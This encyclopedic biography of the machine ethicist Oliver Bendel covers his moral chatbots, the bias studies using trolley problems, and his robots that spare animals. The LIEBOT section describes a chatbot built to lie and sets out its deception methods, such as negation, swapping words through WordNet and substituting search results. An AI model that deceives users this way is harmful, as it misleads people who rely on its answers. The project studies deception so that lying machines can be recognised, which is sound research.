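# Oliver Bendel: career, machine ethics projects and books

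## Education, doctorate and early career

Oliver Bendel, born in Ulm, Germany, in 1968, is a philosopher of technology and a scholar of business informatics, the study of how organisations use information systems. Since 2009 he has been a professor at the School of Business of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW). His best-known creations are small chatbots and robots that follow explicit moral rules, and one chatbot built to lie. He also writes and edits German-language reference books on the ethics of machines. Before all this, he spent several years working on software that teaches people, the subject of his doctorate.

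### Machine ethics, information ethics and robot ethics

Bendel works in three overlapping fields, including information ethics and machine ethics. In a 2018 keynote, *KI und Robotik*, he defined information ethics as dealing with morality in the information society and examining the opportunities and risks of information and communication technology. Machine ethics deals with the morality of partly or fully autonomous machines. He calls it a discipline of both design and reflection, since its practitioners work with roboticists and AI researchers to build the machines they study.

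Robot ethics is harder to define. In their 2021 chapter on social robots, *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, Bendel and Kreis list several competing meanings. Some scholars treat robot ethics as the part of machine ethics that concerns robots. Others use the term for the debate over whether machines could have moral rights, or for the study of the consequences of using robots. In its broad sense, the term covers all moral questions about robots and their use.

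A care robot shows how the fields differ. Bendel (2019), in *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht*, describes machines that carry drinks, meals and medicines to nursing home rooms or help a carer lift a patient. If a resident refuses the evening tablet that such a robot brings her, machine ethics covers both deciding whether the robot should accept the refusal, remind her later or call a nurse, and turning that decision into a rule the robot can follow.

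The same robot has cameras and microphones. Face recognition helps it give the tablet to the right person, but it can also be used to estimate her age, sex and mood, and Bendel suspects that insurers would like the data. Information ethics covers what the robot may record and who may see it. Robot ethics, in the broad sense, concerns whether the home should use the robot at all. A resident gains independence because she can send it on errands all day, which no nurse or relative would put up with. Bendel also sees a danger that human carers will come less often as the robot becomes more capable.

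These fields overlap. Bendel and Kreis discuss the robot as a possible spy in the home under social robots, but note that information ethics covers the topic too. They also explain that "moral machine" is a technical term, like "artificial intelligence", for a machine whose developers try to reproduce certain aspects of human morality without supposing that it is moral in the way a person is. In an interview, *Machine morality reflects certain aspects of human morality*, Bendel called the debate about whether machines are "truly moral" superfluous. Defining the term this way settles the dispute over wording but leaves open how much of human morality a programmed rule can capture, which his later prototypes were meant to find out.

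### Konstanz

Bendel earned an M.A. in philosophy and German philology and a diploma in information science at the University of Konstanz. *Scientist*, the biography on his own website, lists his main philosophical interests as the emergence of the concept of race in the 18th century, the pre-Socratics (especially the atomists Leucippus and Democritus), René Descartes, David Hume and animal ethics. In information science he was drawn to information ethics and robot ethics. Decades later he returned to his interest in animals through work on household robots that spare them.

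Bendel gives no years for his degrees, but the bibliography of his 2004 conference paper, *Merkmale, Ziele und Funktionen pädagogischer Agenten*, provides one early date. It lists a 1998 book by the information scientist Rainer Kuhlen about the German federal election in online forums, published by Konstanz's university press, with Bendel credited as a collaborator.

In the foreword to *Soziale Roboter* (2021), a volume he edited, Bendel writes that he has dealt with ethical topics since the 1980s and was already working on information ethics and robot ethics in the 1990s. This is his own recollection from decades later, and his 2004 paper shows little sign of this interest.

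### E-learning and the doctorate at St. Gallen

After Konstanz, Bendel worked in Germany and Switzerland as a project manager for new media, according to *Contact*, a shorter biography on his website. He names no employers for this period. He then headed the Competence Center E-Learning at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and, around the turn of the millennium, began research there on human-like software for learners.

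e-mentor's *The Learning Center at the University of St. Gallen*, a profile from about 2003, describes the centre as a research and consulting unit under the chair of Andrea Back. It names Bendel, who was on the university's staff, as the director of the centre's projects with companies and public bodies. In 2001 the centre assessed learning platforms for Credit Suisse and helped to develop a training system for Swissair. The system broke each job down into competencies so that every employee could have a matching training programme. In the second half of 2002 the centre planned a mix of online and classroom training for the police academy of Baden-Württemberg. Bendel also co-wrote a book on corporate e-learning with Back and Daniel Stoller-Schai, published in October 2001.

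In one of its commissions, the centre studied the potential of "pedagogical agents" for the e-learning company Viviance from late 2001 to early 2002. Bendel wrote his 378-page dissertation on the same subject, *Pädagogische Agenten im Corporate E-Learning* ("Pedagogical Agents in Corporate E-Learning", 2003). St. Gallen awarded him a Dr. oec., a doctorate in economics and business, for work in business informatics.

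### What a pedagogical agent does

Bendel presented the 2004 paper at an information science symposium in Chur. The paper summarizes the core of this research and refers to the dissertation for the definition, categories and survey of existing systems.

A software agent is a program that assists with tasks and pursues goals with some independence. Bendel defines a pedagogical agent as a software agent that conveys knowledge and guides and accompanies people while they learn. It can be a separate learning system or part of a larger one, such as a course website. It usually plays a teacher, adviser or expert and looks human, with a face, a body and clothes. It has animated gestures and facial expressions, and it speaks or displays text. Bendel distinguishes the agent from the avatar, which is only the visible figure. For example, a picture that represents a user in a chat room is an avatar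 with no software agent behind it.

He then worked out what such a program could do for a learner. He adapted four categories of action from earlier literature and gave each four functions.

| Category | What happens | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent passes knowledge to the learner in one direction | Introduction, explanation, presentation, demonstration |
| Communication | Agent and learner exchange messages | Help, tutoring, conversation, feedback |
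| Transaction | The agent obtains content, services or products for the learner | Search, filtering, handling of the deal, transfer |
| Interaction | Agent, learner and learning system act on one another | Pointing things out, navigation, evaluation, personalisation |

Bendel did not claim that the list was complete. In a footnote he suggested that agents might also summarise or translate texts, or take over chores such as exam registration and library loans.

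In Bendel's entry, the evaluation function lets an agent assess what a learner knows and how well she is progressing. If a bank employee takes an online course on new lending rules, for example, the agent analyses her profile, sets her a test and scores her answers and exercises. The personalisation function can then use this assessment to skip a chapter she has mastered or change the agent's manner towards her. Bendel adds that the agent may also send the data to "responsible persons" for further use, which in a company could well mean her superiors. He does not discuss whether she should know about this or have a say in it. Bendel (2014) addressed this kind of problem ten years later, warning in an article on robots in health care that they could become spies in people's homes and in clinics.

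### Eight agents and no transactions

Bendel compared this scheme with eight well-known agents, most of them prototypes from universities and research institutes. They were Gandalf from the MIT Media Laboratory, Steve and Adele from the University of Southern California, PPP-Persona from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Herman the Bug and Cosmo from North Carolina State University, AutoTutor, and Vincent.

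All eight agents could introduce themselves and their surroundings, explain, present and demonstrate, and Steve was particularly good at demonstrations. All could also communicate in several ways, with Gandalf and Herman the Bug notable for their odd or witty remarks. The agents varied more in how they interacted with learners. Many helped with navigation, some evaluated the learner, and few adapted to the individual, and then only to a limited degree.

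None of the agents carried out transactions. A transaction in Bendel's sense starts when the learner needs something the course does not contain, such as a further text on lending rules. The agent would search the internet for it, filter the results, settle the terms with another agent or a human supplier, and open or save the file for the learner. For a printed book, the agent could place the order and leave delivery to the post. Bendel attributed the lack of transactions partly to the agents' inability to move between computer systems and partly to the closed design of the systems they ran on.

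Bendel chose the eight systems because they were famous and other researchers had written about them, so they are not a representative sample of what existed. Two companies, Extempo Systems and Artificial Life, were selling pedagogical agents at the time, and he mentions them but leaves them out of the comparison. Academic prototypes, built to study questions such as how learners respond to an animated teacher, had little reason to include transaction functions. At the end of the paper, he words the result more cautiously, describing these functions as "hardly" present instead of absent. The result is still plausible for these eight systems, which could talk and explain but could do almost nothing outside their own programs.

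### Dortmund and Weingarten

By October 2004, when he presented the paper, Bendel had moved to the Fraunhofer Institute for Software and Systems Engineering (ISST) in Dortmund, where he headed a working group on business communication. He proposed a remedy for the missing transactions based on the institute's research on animated characters for mobile phones. A character that could move from phone to phone, or go to a website to carry out a task, would no longer be confined to one learning system.

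The Dortmund team was studying four uses for phone characters. A character could read a text message aloud with facial expressions, or live on the phone as a personal assistant. It could also come with a product as an adviser, explaining how to put up a cupboard and connecting the owner to a human if the questions became too hard. The fourth use was as a guide, such as Goethe in Weimar or Einstein in Ulm. In one project, a digital companion was meant to lead children and teenagers through a museum. These were mostly plans. Bendel thought they could be carried out fairly soon, since the first phone characters were just coming onto the market, but he reported no phone agent that had completed a transaction.

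He next headed the Center for Innovation, Media, and Technologies (ZIMT) at the Weingarten University of Applied Sciences in southern Germany. He also taught there, and in *Scientist* he mentions a lecture on the history of ideas and the development of the artificial creature. He gives no dates for Weingarten, but the order of his posts places it between his 2004 work in Dortmund and his appointment at the FHNW in April 2009.

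### From helpful agents to moral ones

Many themes of Bendel's later work already appear in the pedagogical agents, which look human, hold conversations and steer what people do. In *Soziale Roboter*, he retrospectively classifies some of them as social robots, because his 2020 definition includes virtual robots as well as physical ones. In 2004 he wrote of agents, avatars and virtual beings, and did not call any of them robots.

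Bendel's early scheme contains no moral rules. None of its sixteen functions has the agent weigh right and wrong or hold back for the learner's sake. The filtering function comes closest. It lets the agent admit or exclude material by criteria that the developer, the user, a superior or the agent itself can set, but Bendel doesn't mention moral criteria. He assumed that the agent's statements are true, or at least conscientiously checked, provided that someone has assured the quality of the system.

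Nine years later, Bendel questioned that assumption in *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), an article on machine ethics for the magazine *ict*. He recalled his doctorate and asked what would happen if a pedagogical agent told its user the opposite of the truth. The user might learn something false and act on it, perhaps with dramatic consequences. Drawing on his old interest in Descartes, he compared the lying agent to the philosopher's evil demon, an imagined deceiver powerful enough to make a person doubt even their own ideas. He suggested that people might learn to apply the same doubt to machines.

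The entry on agents in Bendel's dictionary *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* (2021) lists three ways human-like software can go wrong: it can say something untrue, violate someone's dignity, or fail as a conversation partner in an emergency. He took up the last of these problems in his work on the GOODBOT, a chatbot for users in distress.

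## The FHNW professorship and the moral chatbots

The FHNW School of Business appointed Bendel professor of business informatics in April 2009. His author's note in a 2013 article on chatbots for the Swiss magazine *UnternehmerZeitung* listed his specialities as knowledge management, social media, mobile business and information ethics (Bendel, 2013). The note did not mention machine ethics, although he had been working on it since at least 2012. That year he was asking how a "robot car" should act when it cannot avoid an accident, according to *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, a paper he co-wrote (Hatemo, Weickhardt et al., 2025). He also had a student test how ordinary chatbots answered people in distress, which led to his first moral chatbot.

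### Building in order to investigate

Bendel's projects tend to follow the same course. He starts with a moral idea and writes rules for a machine that would act on it. He then offers the project at the university, and one or more students build a prototype under his supervision. After testing it, the team considers what the rules missed. *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar* (2026), an announcement that includes a summary of his methods, calls construction "a method of inquiry". Building the prototype shows whether a moral rule can become working software, and running it reveals contradictions that nobody noticed in the written rules.

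GOODBOT and LIEBOT had no budget, and a later chatbot, Miss Tammy, had at most 500 dollars. Student projects last only a few months, which may explain why Bendel and his co-authors usually describe the building of a chatbot in more detail than its testing.

Bendel calls most of the results simple moral machines, which follow a few fixed moral rules in situations that are not very complex. Chatbots suit this approach because they act only through language. In the 2013 article, he observed that researchers in machine ethics had so far focused more on what machines do than on their "speech acts".

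### GOODBOT

In 2012 the student typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into various chatbots. Most responded inappropriately, according to *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, a post on a website about Bendel's work. In a book chapter, *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik*, Bendel recalls that some chatbots replied that the subject did not interest them. Others steered the conversation back to the topic they were programmed for, which he thought one could hardly blame them for. Neither account gives the number of chatbots tested or the number that gave each kind of answer, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

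Bendel then wrote seven meta-rules, general instructions that every response from the new chatbot would have to follow. He published them in 2013, with a reason for each, before anyone had built the chatbot.

| GOODBOT's meta-rule | Bendel's reason |
|---|---|
| 1. It makes clear that it is a machine | The user should not slip into an illusory world, and should know that the help is limited |
| 2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can | The conversation must not make a bad situation worse |
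| 3. It does not hurt the user through its looks, gestures or statements | Developers can check the design against this rule, for example for an avatar that mocks a nationality |
| 4. It does not lie, or makes clear that it is lying | Such a conversation needs trust |
| 5. It is not a moralist and enjoys "cyber-hedonism" | The chatbot may be witty and fun |
| 6. It is not a snitch and does not evaluate conversations | Others could misuse what the user types |
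| 7. It brings the user back to reality after a while | Too much time in the virtual world is bad for the user, though a real problem takes priority |

Bendel expected the rules to conflict. In *The GOODBOT Project*, an article for the online magazine *Telepolis* that FHNW (2016) dates to May 2016, he asks what should happen if the truth hurts the user, and whether a chatbot that reads someone's internet address is already a spy. Three business informatics students built the prototype in 2013 and early 2014 and changed two rules during the project. Under the new rule 4, GOODBOT generally does not lie unless honesty would breach rule 3. For example, it must never say yes if a user asks whether he is ugly. The new rule 6 lets it evaluate a conversation, but only to improve its own statements and questions.

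The students used Verbot, a free chatbot engine that ran on a local computer. They added a knowledge base of alarming words and sentences, each worth a number of points. Suppose a young man starts a chat. GOODBOT asks for his name, age, gender, place of residence and circumstances, and may already class him as at risk because of his age and work situation. Later he writes that he has lost his job. This matches an entry in the knowledge base and adds points to his score, while neutral remarks add none. He then writes that he wants to harm himself, and his score is now high enough for GOODBOT to escalate. On the first two levels, it asks further questions and tries to calm or encourage him. On the third, it gives him an emergency number and asks him to call.

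Emergency numbers usually work in only one country, so GOODBOT uses the user's IP address, which identifies his internet connection, to find the right one. In his 2016 article, Bendel instead describes GOODBOT offering to open a hotline's website if the computer is online. In both versions, GOODBOT puts the user's safety ahead of some of his privacy. Bendel stresses that the team chose this priority and the chatbot merely applied it.

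The main strength of fixed rules is that anyone can read them in advance, and a sentence in the knowledge base always receives its assigned points. But GOODBOT recognised only the words its designers had anticipated. A user who hinted at his despair, or misspelled the key word, might never have reached the third level. Bendel's 2016 article reports no trial with users, and he wrote that such a system would need extensive testing before anyone relied on it. By 2013 he had also discussed connecting such a chatbot to an automated police call, which carries many risks.

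### LIEBOT

The 2013 magazine article ended with the suggestion that a good chatbot might need a bad one beside it, like a pair of police officers in an interrogation. That September Bendel proposed a chatbot that lies. Kevin Schwegler, a business informatics student, built it in 2016 for his bachelor's thesis. The project reversed GOODBOT's fourth meta-rule, creating what Bendel calls a Munchausen machine, one that systematically produces untruths.

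*The LIEBOT Project* (2016), by Bendel, Schwegler and Bradley Richards, explains why someone might build a lying machine. Software was writing more and more of the text on news sites, and chatbots were spreading. An operator could make these systems distort the truth in its own interest, or an attacker could take them over. Building a lying machine would show how this works. Schwegler's thesis used the results to discuss how developers can protect their sources and how users can recognise a lying machine. The team hoped the lessons would help in building "Kant machines", which are designed to favour the truth.

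LIEBOT ran on a public website and talked about any subject, but it specialised in energy drinks and tourism in Basel, for which it had prepared lies. Otherwise it took a statement from an outside source, treated it as true and altered it. Schwegler described ten strategies. The chatbot could negate a statement, use a database of false ones, leave information out, add some, or swap information at random or deliberately. It could also change the tense, the form of a comparison or the context, or manipulate the user's question. Schwegler built most of these, sometimes in combination, and gave them different probabilities so that LIEBOT did not lie all the time. *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, a later post on the website about Bendel's work, mentions only seven strategies, possibly the number Schwegler built.

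One form of deliberate swapping uses WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges English words from general to specific. To replace "car" in a true statement, LIEBOT goes up one level to "motor vehicle" and another to "self-propelled vehicle". It then picks a different branch at random, such as "locomotive", and a random word below that, such as "electric locomotive". An earlier version went up only one level, but the substitutes were often too similar to the original word.

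Few people would fall for the locomotive, but another method produced more believable results. When someone asked LIEBOT in the summer of 2016 who the president of the United States was, it passed the question to the search engine Yahoo and received "Barack Obama". It then searched for that name, looked at the suggestions under "People also search for" and answered "Donald Trump". LIEBOT had no means of checking that a substitute was false, and the same answer would have been true a few months later. The team acknowledged that some of LIEBOT's strategies could fail to produce an untruth.

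The AI researcher Raúl Rojas argued in 2013 that robots do not know the truth and therefore cannot lie. Bendel and his co-authors replied by asking what else to call it when a machine intentionally distorts the truth. Their reply assumes that a machine can have intentions, which Rojas would deny. Hammwöhner had already treated intention as the crucial issue in *Können Computer lügen?* (2003). He considered the ability to have intentions necessary but not sufficient for lying, and examined whether it makes sense to ascribe intentions to computers.

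*Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* gives a better answer, arguing that the developers programmed the intent into LIEBOT, which lies on their behalf. This concedes Rojas's point about the machine and puts the responsibility on people. LIEBOT's avatar also had a nose that grew like Pinocchio's when the chatbot produced an untruth, so it arguably kept to the second half of GOODBOT's original rule 4, which allowed lies if the chatbot made them clear. The project's practical warning still holds despite Rojas's objection, because a false sentence can mislead a reader whether or not the machine knows the truth.

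Bendel also uses intent to distinguish Munchausen machines from today's language models, which often make false statements that no one planned. He does not count these "hallucinations" as lies in the strict sense, but he thinks a deliberately manipulated language model comes very close to LIEBOT.

LIEBOT did not last. In the handbook chapter *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020), Bendel reports that some of the outside systems it depended on disappeared and that, without a budget, he could only leave its "corpse" on an Amazon server.

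### BESTBOT

In 2017 the team decided to develop GOODBOT further, and work on BESTBOT began in March 2018. BESTBOT was meant to notice problems that users did not put into words, and like LIEBOT it would draw on online sources. In the trade magazine *Netzwoche*, Bendel (2018) described a plan to combine text analysis with a camera and possibly voice analysis. GOODBOT had to ask users their age, whereas BESTBOT could estimate it from the face and use simpler language with a child. It could also read the user's emotions and compare them with what the user wrote. If the two matched, the chat would continue normally or stay at a low level of escalation. If they conflicted, BESTBOT would have to respond.

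The prototype did much of this, according to The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma*. If a user looked sad, BESTBOT asked how he was. If he wrote that he was fine but his face suggested otherwise, BESTBOT pointed out the discrepancy, though it gave his words more weight than his expression. The last level was an emergency number, as with GOODBOT. The list of rules had grown to twelve, but the team had not yet implemented the two that required BESTBOT to remain objective and to disclose contradictions between its sources.

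The camera conflicted with the rule against spying. Bendel listed the problems himself before the prototype was finished. Strangers might gain access to the recordings and link them with other data, and faulty sensors or algorithms could lead to false conclusions about a person. Over time the system could build a personality profile. He thought demanding real names was irresponsible and preferred nicknames, but noted that face recognition can identify many people anyway from the pictures they have left online. Users might switch the camera off if an operator explained all this honestly.

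BESTBOT therefore asked for consent, explained what it would do with the data and let users delete everything. Under these conditions, the team thought the benefits outweighed the risks. *The Bestbot project* (Bendel, Studer and Richards, 2019) still called the chatbot a moral machine "with some immoral implications". Bendel, who criticises face recognition more generally, told The Decoder that large companies were very unlikely to give users the same freedom. The meta-rules can stop the chatbot from passing on a recording, but they cannot bind whoever runs the server, and users have no way to check what the operator does.

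### Miss Tammy

All of these chatbots followed rules that people had written. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bendel turned to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and compose their own answers. Developers had already given these models some moral restrictions, and Bendel proposed adding to these through "moral prompt engineering", or writing instructions for a model so that its answers follow chosen moral or social rules.

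Myriam Rellstab tried this in her bachelor's thesis. The project ran from February 2024 to February 2025 and produced Miss Tammy, a chatbot meant to help pupils settle conflicts and talk to each other constructively online. The name is a play on "taming". In *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering*, Rellstab and Bendel (2025) describe how they built the chatbot as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a subscriber can configure without programming. At the time, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

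The moral content came from netiquettes, rules of good behaviour for online communication. Bendel had written one for social media in 2010. Rellstab visited dozens of Swiss school websites and chose netiquettes that were short, concrete and easy to understand. Miss Tammy had to follow them and use them to judge what pupils did. Rellstab uploaded some as files that the system could search when composing an answer, and linked to others.

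She also assigned the chatbot the roles of coach, mentor and tutor, and gave it 29 questions pupils might ask and 50 instructions. One instruction was to warn about online dangers without causing fear. Sample dialogues showed the behaviour she wanted. In one, a pupil proposes a hate page about a teacher, and a classmate suggests talking to the teacher or the school management instead.

Twenty pupils aged 14 to 16, from two classes at a Swiss school, took part in the external test. One group used Miss Tammy and the other used standard GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 6, Miss Tammy averaged 5.38 for politeness and appropriateness, and GPT-4o averaged 4.47. 98.33% of Miss Tammy's answers were clearly worded, compared with 88.33% of GPT-4o's. Miss Tammy's answers averaged 232 words and GPT-4o's averaged 240, so longer replies alone don't explain the difference.

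Rellstab and Bendel call Miss Tammy "significantly better" at polite and appropriate answers, but they report no statistical test and no spread of the ratings. With so few pupils, a handful of generous raters in one group could account for part of the gap. The project's main question was whether the chatbot calms conflicts, but the ratings measure only how polite and clear its answers were, and nobody followed a real quarrel to see how it ended. The test makes it plausible that instructions and examples help a model answer more politely.

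*ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compared 11 prompting methods across four families of language models, gives some support to Rellstab's use of examples. Short prompts with worked examples did better than elaborate multi-stage reasoning, and the examples made the models' moral answers more stable and harder to subvert. Miss Tammy's fifty instructions make a long prompt, however, and a shorter one might have worked as well.

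Miss Tammy can respond to a problem that no one listed in advance, which GOODBOT could not. But its replies vary from one conversation to the next, so a particular sentence is not guaranteed a particular answer. The team also did not fully control its instructions. Opening the wrong tab in OpenAI's editor changed them, and in early 2025 uploaded files vanished from many custom GPTs, so the team had to rebuild Miss Tammy. The pupils had tested an earlier version.

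Rellstab and Bendel also object on moral grounds that the pupils had no say in the standards Miss Tammy applied, which could undermine their autonomy. They note that a human mentor also brings fixed values but can respond to a pupil's doubts and change her mind.

### Language models and the trolley problem

While Miss Tammy's prompts were meant to improve a model's behaviour, another FHNW project used prompts to expose bias. It began in one of Bendel's courses, where Şahan Hatemo ran a small study that gave the model Llama-2 eight personas of different nationalities or ethnicities. In a larger study, Hatemo and colleagues then tested three small open models (LLaMA-3.1, Mistral's Ministral and Qwen2.5), each with seven or eight billion parameters.

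They used three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the one person stops the trolley. In the footbridge version, someone must push a large man off a bridge to stop it. The team combined 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders into 852 personas and told each model to answer as that person, "with all the typical stereotypes". Another language model sorted the answers, with human checks.

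The team compared the models' answers with people's answers to a survey on the Moral Machine website, where more than 68,000 people responded to each version. The table shows how often people and models chose to sacrifice the one person, with all three versions combined. The models' rates are calculated from the deviations the team reports.

| Nationality | Human respondents | Mistral | LLaMA | Qwen |
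|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 73.6% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 64.5% |
| Brazilian | 70.4% | 91.1% | 76.6% | 42.1% |
| French | 72.7% | 54.0% | 87.7% | 31.6% |
| German | 69.8% | 79.7% | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| Russian | 66.6% | 88.4% | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| Spanish | 70.7% | 82.9% | 66.5% | 38.8% |

The human answers differed by only seven percentage points across the six countries, while the models' answers varied widely. The largest gap was in the switch version, where 90.5% of French respondents pulled the lever but only about 20% of Qwen's French personas did. Gender and age usually mattered less than nationality. One exception was Mistral, which exceeded the human figure by 10.8 points for Russian women and 30.2 for Russian men.

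Hatemo and colleagues conclude that such biases make the models' reliability doubtful when the stakes are high. But the prompt asked for stereotypes, so the results show each model's stereotypes of a French or Russian person more than how it would decide by itself. The team also translated the prompts into the six countries' languages. If each persona answered in its own language, as the design suggests, the effects of nationality and language can't be separated. The human sample is also biased, since almost 69% of the respondents were men and most were young.

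Wording alone can also change a model's moral judgement. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that responses shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 27 scenarios in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, but testing more models does not remove this problem unless the wording varies too.

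Agreement with the survey is not a moral standard either. In his work on the robot car, Bendel concluded that a machine should neither count its possible human victims nor rank them by characteristics such as age or gender. On that view, a car should not make such choices at all, even if it chose as the survey's majority did.

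## Robots that spare animals and machines whose users set the rules

Bendel thinks a machine may rank animals, though he does not want a robot car to rank its possible human victims. Few people would object if a car gave priority to a rare species, and such decisions are simpler than those in accidents that endanger people. Decisions about animals are therefore suitable for simple moral machines. From 2013, Bendel argued that his own field had overlooked animals.

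### Animals as a gap in machine ethics

Robot vacuum cleaners suck up beetles and spiders. Robot mowers injure hedgehogs, combine harvesters kill fawns, and the rotors of wind turbines strike birds and bats. An animal cannot make an informed decision about such a machine, so its safety depends on the machine's builders. Yet machine ethics dealt almost exclusively with humans, as Bendel observed in *Considerations about the relationship between animal and machine ethics*, an article published online in December 2013. He made the same point to Digital Trends in 2018.

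The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse (2022) reviewed hundreds of papers on AI ethics and found only four that dealt with AI's effects on animals in a general way, including Bendel's 2018 article on animal-friendly machines. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* also lists Bendel among the few exceptions in a field that has largely ignored animals.

Engineers were working on machines that spare animals before Bendel was. In his 2022 review, *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines*, he describes a drone project that the German Aerospace Center began in 1999. The drone uses a thermal camera to search fields for fawns so that someone can carry them to safety before the harvester arrives. Bendel contributed a way to write down which animals a machine should spare and why.

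### Annotated decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram in which the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions lead to an action. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), Bendel proposed attaching written reasons to the questions. Moral reasons are required, and the developer can add others about cost or operational safety. The reasons are numbered, and the developer can rank them by priority.

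The developer first chooses one task, because a narrow focus can turn even a complicated machine into a simple moral one. The developer then sets a goal, such as saving lives or preventing injuries, and lists the actions open to the machine. After that, the developer writes the questions, each of which should have a clear answer that the available sensors can supply. Bendel considers 10 to 20 questions manageable. Finally, the developer checks the tree for loops, dead ends and errors.

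His main example is a car that brakes for animals. The car looks for objects less than 40 metres ahead, though Bendel would replace this figure with a formula based on speed. It makes an emergency stop for humans, but its response to animals depends on the species. It avoids large animals, takes special care with rare ones and does not brake for insects or molluscs. The last rule is economic, since a car that stopped for every insect might not move at all in summer. Readers of the notes can see where practicality outweighs the animal's life, and can object.

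The car remained a concept. Bendel presented it to Daimler and Audi and had the impression that people there regarded dead small animals as collateral damage. He acknowledges that some countries may forbid drivers to brake for small animals, and suggests that the system should work only when there is hardly any traffic.

### LADYBIRD

Bendel got further with LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, publishing a design study in 2014 and a decision tree in 2015. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) explains that many people like these beetles, which crawl slowly and help gardeners by eating aphids. A small animal that strays indoors often cannot escape a vacuum cleaner, but a resident could carry it outside.

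He planned three ways for the robot to recognise a ladybird. A colour sensor would detect red or yellow, pattern recognition would measure the spots and the distances between them, and image recognition would identify the whole animal. The robot needs more than one method because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. The table goes through the tree's questions in order.

| Question | How the robot finds out | Bendel's reason | Action |
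|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything in the way? | Camera and ultrasound | Cleaning is the robot's main task, so only an exception should interrupt it | If not, keep vacuuming |
| Is it an animal? | Colour, pattern and image recognition | Many people think it wrong to hurt animals, especially harmless or useful ones | If not, check other factors |
| Is it small enough to suck in? | Size measurement | The nozzle is no danger to a cat but could kill a ladybird | If not, no need to shut down |
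| Is it a kind to spare? | Pattern and image recognition | Ladybirds are useful and well liked, but some owners want spiders gone | If so, stop at once |

Bendel also considers a pet snake or lizard that has escaped from its terrarium and may be injured. The robot should stop in front of it and alert the user, or try to scare it away.

Three business informatics students built the prototype in 2017. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019), they used ready-made modules, adapted the tree and programmed the rules in Java. They had little time and little experience with sensors, so they installed only the colour sensor. The robot recognised a stylised ladybird, stopped in front of it and sounded an alarm. In his 2022 review, Bendel writes that he does not know why the team chose a woman's scream as the alarm.

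The robot relied on colour alone, so it could not tell a ladybird from the pizza. The prototype showed that a machine can follow a rule to spare animals, but not that it can recognise them. Bendel calls the robot primitive and admits that ladybirds on living room floors are not a pressing problem, but he wanted to illustrate a principle.

Like GOODBOT's list of alarming words, a fixed tree is predictable but cannot deal with cases its developer left out. Bendel gives the example of a nail on the road, which can do considerable damage but is tiny, while his car brakes for big objects. A developer could keep adding questions about nails and other hazards, but the tree would eventually become too large to use. Bendel prefers to leave some cases out. He also warns that sensor readings may be uncertain, that people may deliberately mislead a machine's cameras, and that the moral rules may clash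 with the software that runs the rest of the robot.

Another objection is that morality involves empathy as well as measurement. Bendel notes that many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. He answers that developers should not ignore such feelings, but that a decision tree can make the discussion more rational, since ugly or rare animals also deserve protection. LADYBIRD fits this answer badly because it spares a popular beetle, while its tree allows an exception for spiders, which are also useful predators.

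### HAPPY HEDGEHOG

For his next animal-friendly robot, Bendel chose a more serious problem, the killing of hedgehogs by robot mowers. He estimates that the mowers kill thousands a year worldwide, most of them young. Nobody has counted the deaths rigorously, but Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021). No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected dependent young at all. Some mowers caused extensive injuries, while others consistently did no damage.

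Four FHNW students built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a self-driving mower, between June 2019 and January 2020. When its thermal camera detects something warm, the mower pauses and points a second camera at the object, using a lamp at night. Image recognition software, which the team trained on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs, then checks whether the object is a hedgehog. If it is, the mower stops working for longer.

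Bendel reports in his 2022 review that the prototype recognised hedgehogs "with ease" in the laboratory, but he gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. He expects difficulties in real gardens, where a hedgehog may be facing the other way, the grass may be tall and dense, or the lens may be dirty. Under the original plan, the mower would also drive the hedgehog away and inform the owner. Bendel still lists a message to the owner as a useful addition, since on a golf course there may be nobody close enough to hear an alarm.

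A simpler remedy may be a mower that is harmless on contact, like the commercial mowers that did no damage in Rasmussen's tests. Such a mower does not need to recognise a hedgehog, so a dirty lens does not make it dangerous. A mower that recognises the animal, however, can avoid hitting it at all.

Like LADYBIRD, HAPPY HEDGEHOG followed a fixed moral rule, but it had no annotated decision tree. Its software learned from pictures what counts as a hedgehog, so nobody could read in advance which animals the rule would protect.

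### The morality menu

The students who worked on LADYBIRD wanted it to kill spiders. Bendel thinks this is immoral, but he looked for ways to accommodate such wishes. One idea was a "kill button" for particular animals. The other was a morality menu, a set of switches that an owner or user sets to transfer moral preferences to a machine. He calls the result a proxy machine, because it carries out moral rules on a person's behalf and has no consciousness or responsibility of its own.

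In 2018 Bendel designed one menu for LADYBIRD and another for a voice assistant like Google Duplex, which phones businesses to make bookings for its owner. A slider on the second menu set whether the assistant sounded human or mechanical. He published the proposal in January 2019.

Three students then built a menu for a chatbot called MOBO, finishing in January 2020. According to *The CARE-MOMO Project*, a page on the website about Bendel's work, the user enters some personal details and then switches nine rules of conduct on or off. One rule sets how MOBO addresses the user. For example, MOBO might greet a user called Anna Keller as "Ms Keller" on the formal setting and call her "Anna" if she moves the slider, which leaves the other eight rules unchanged.

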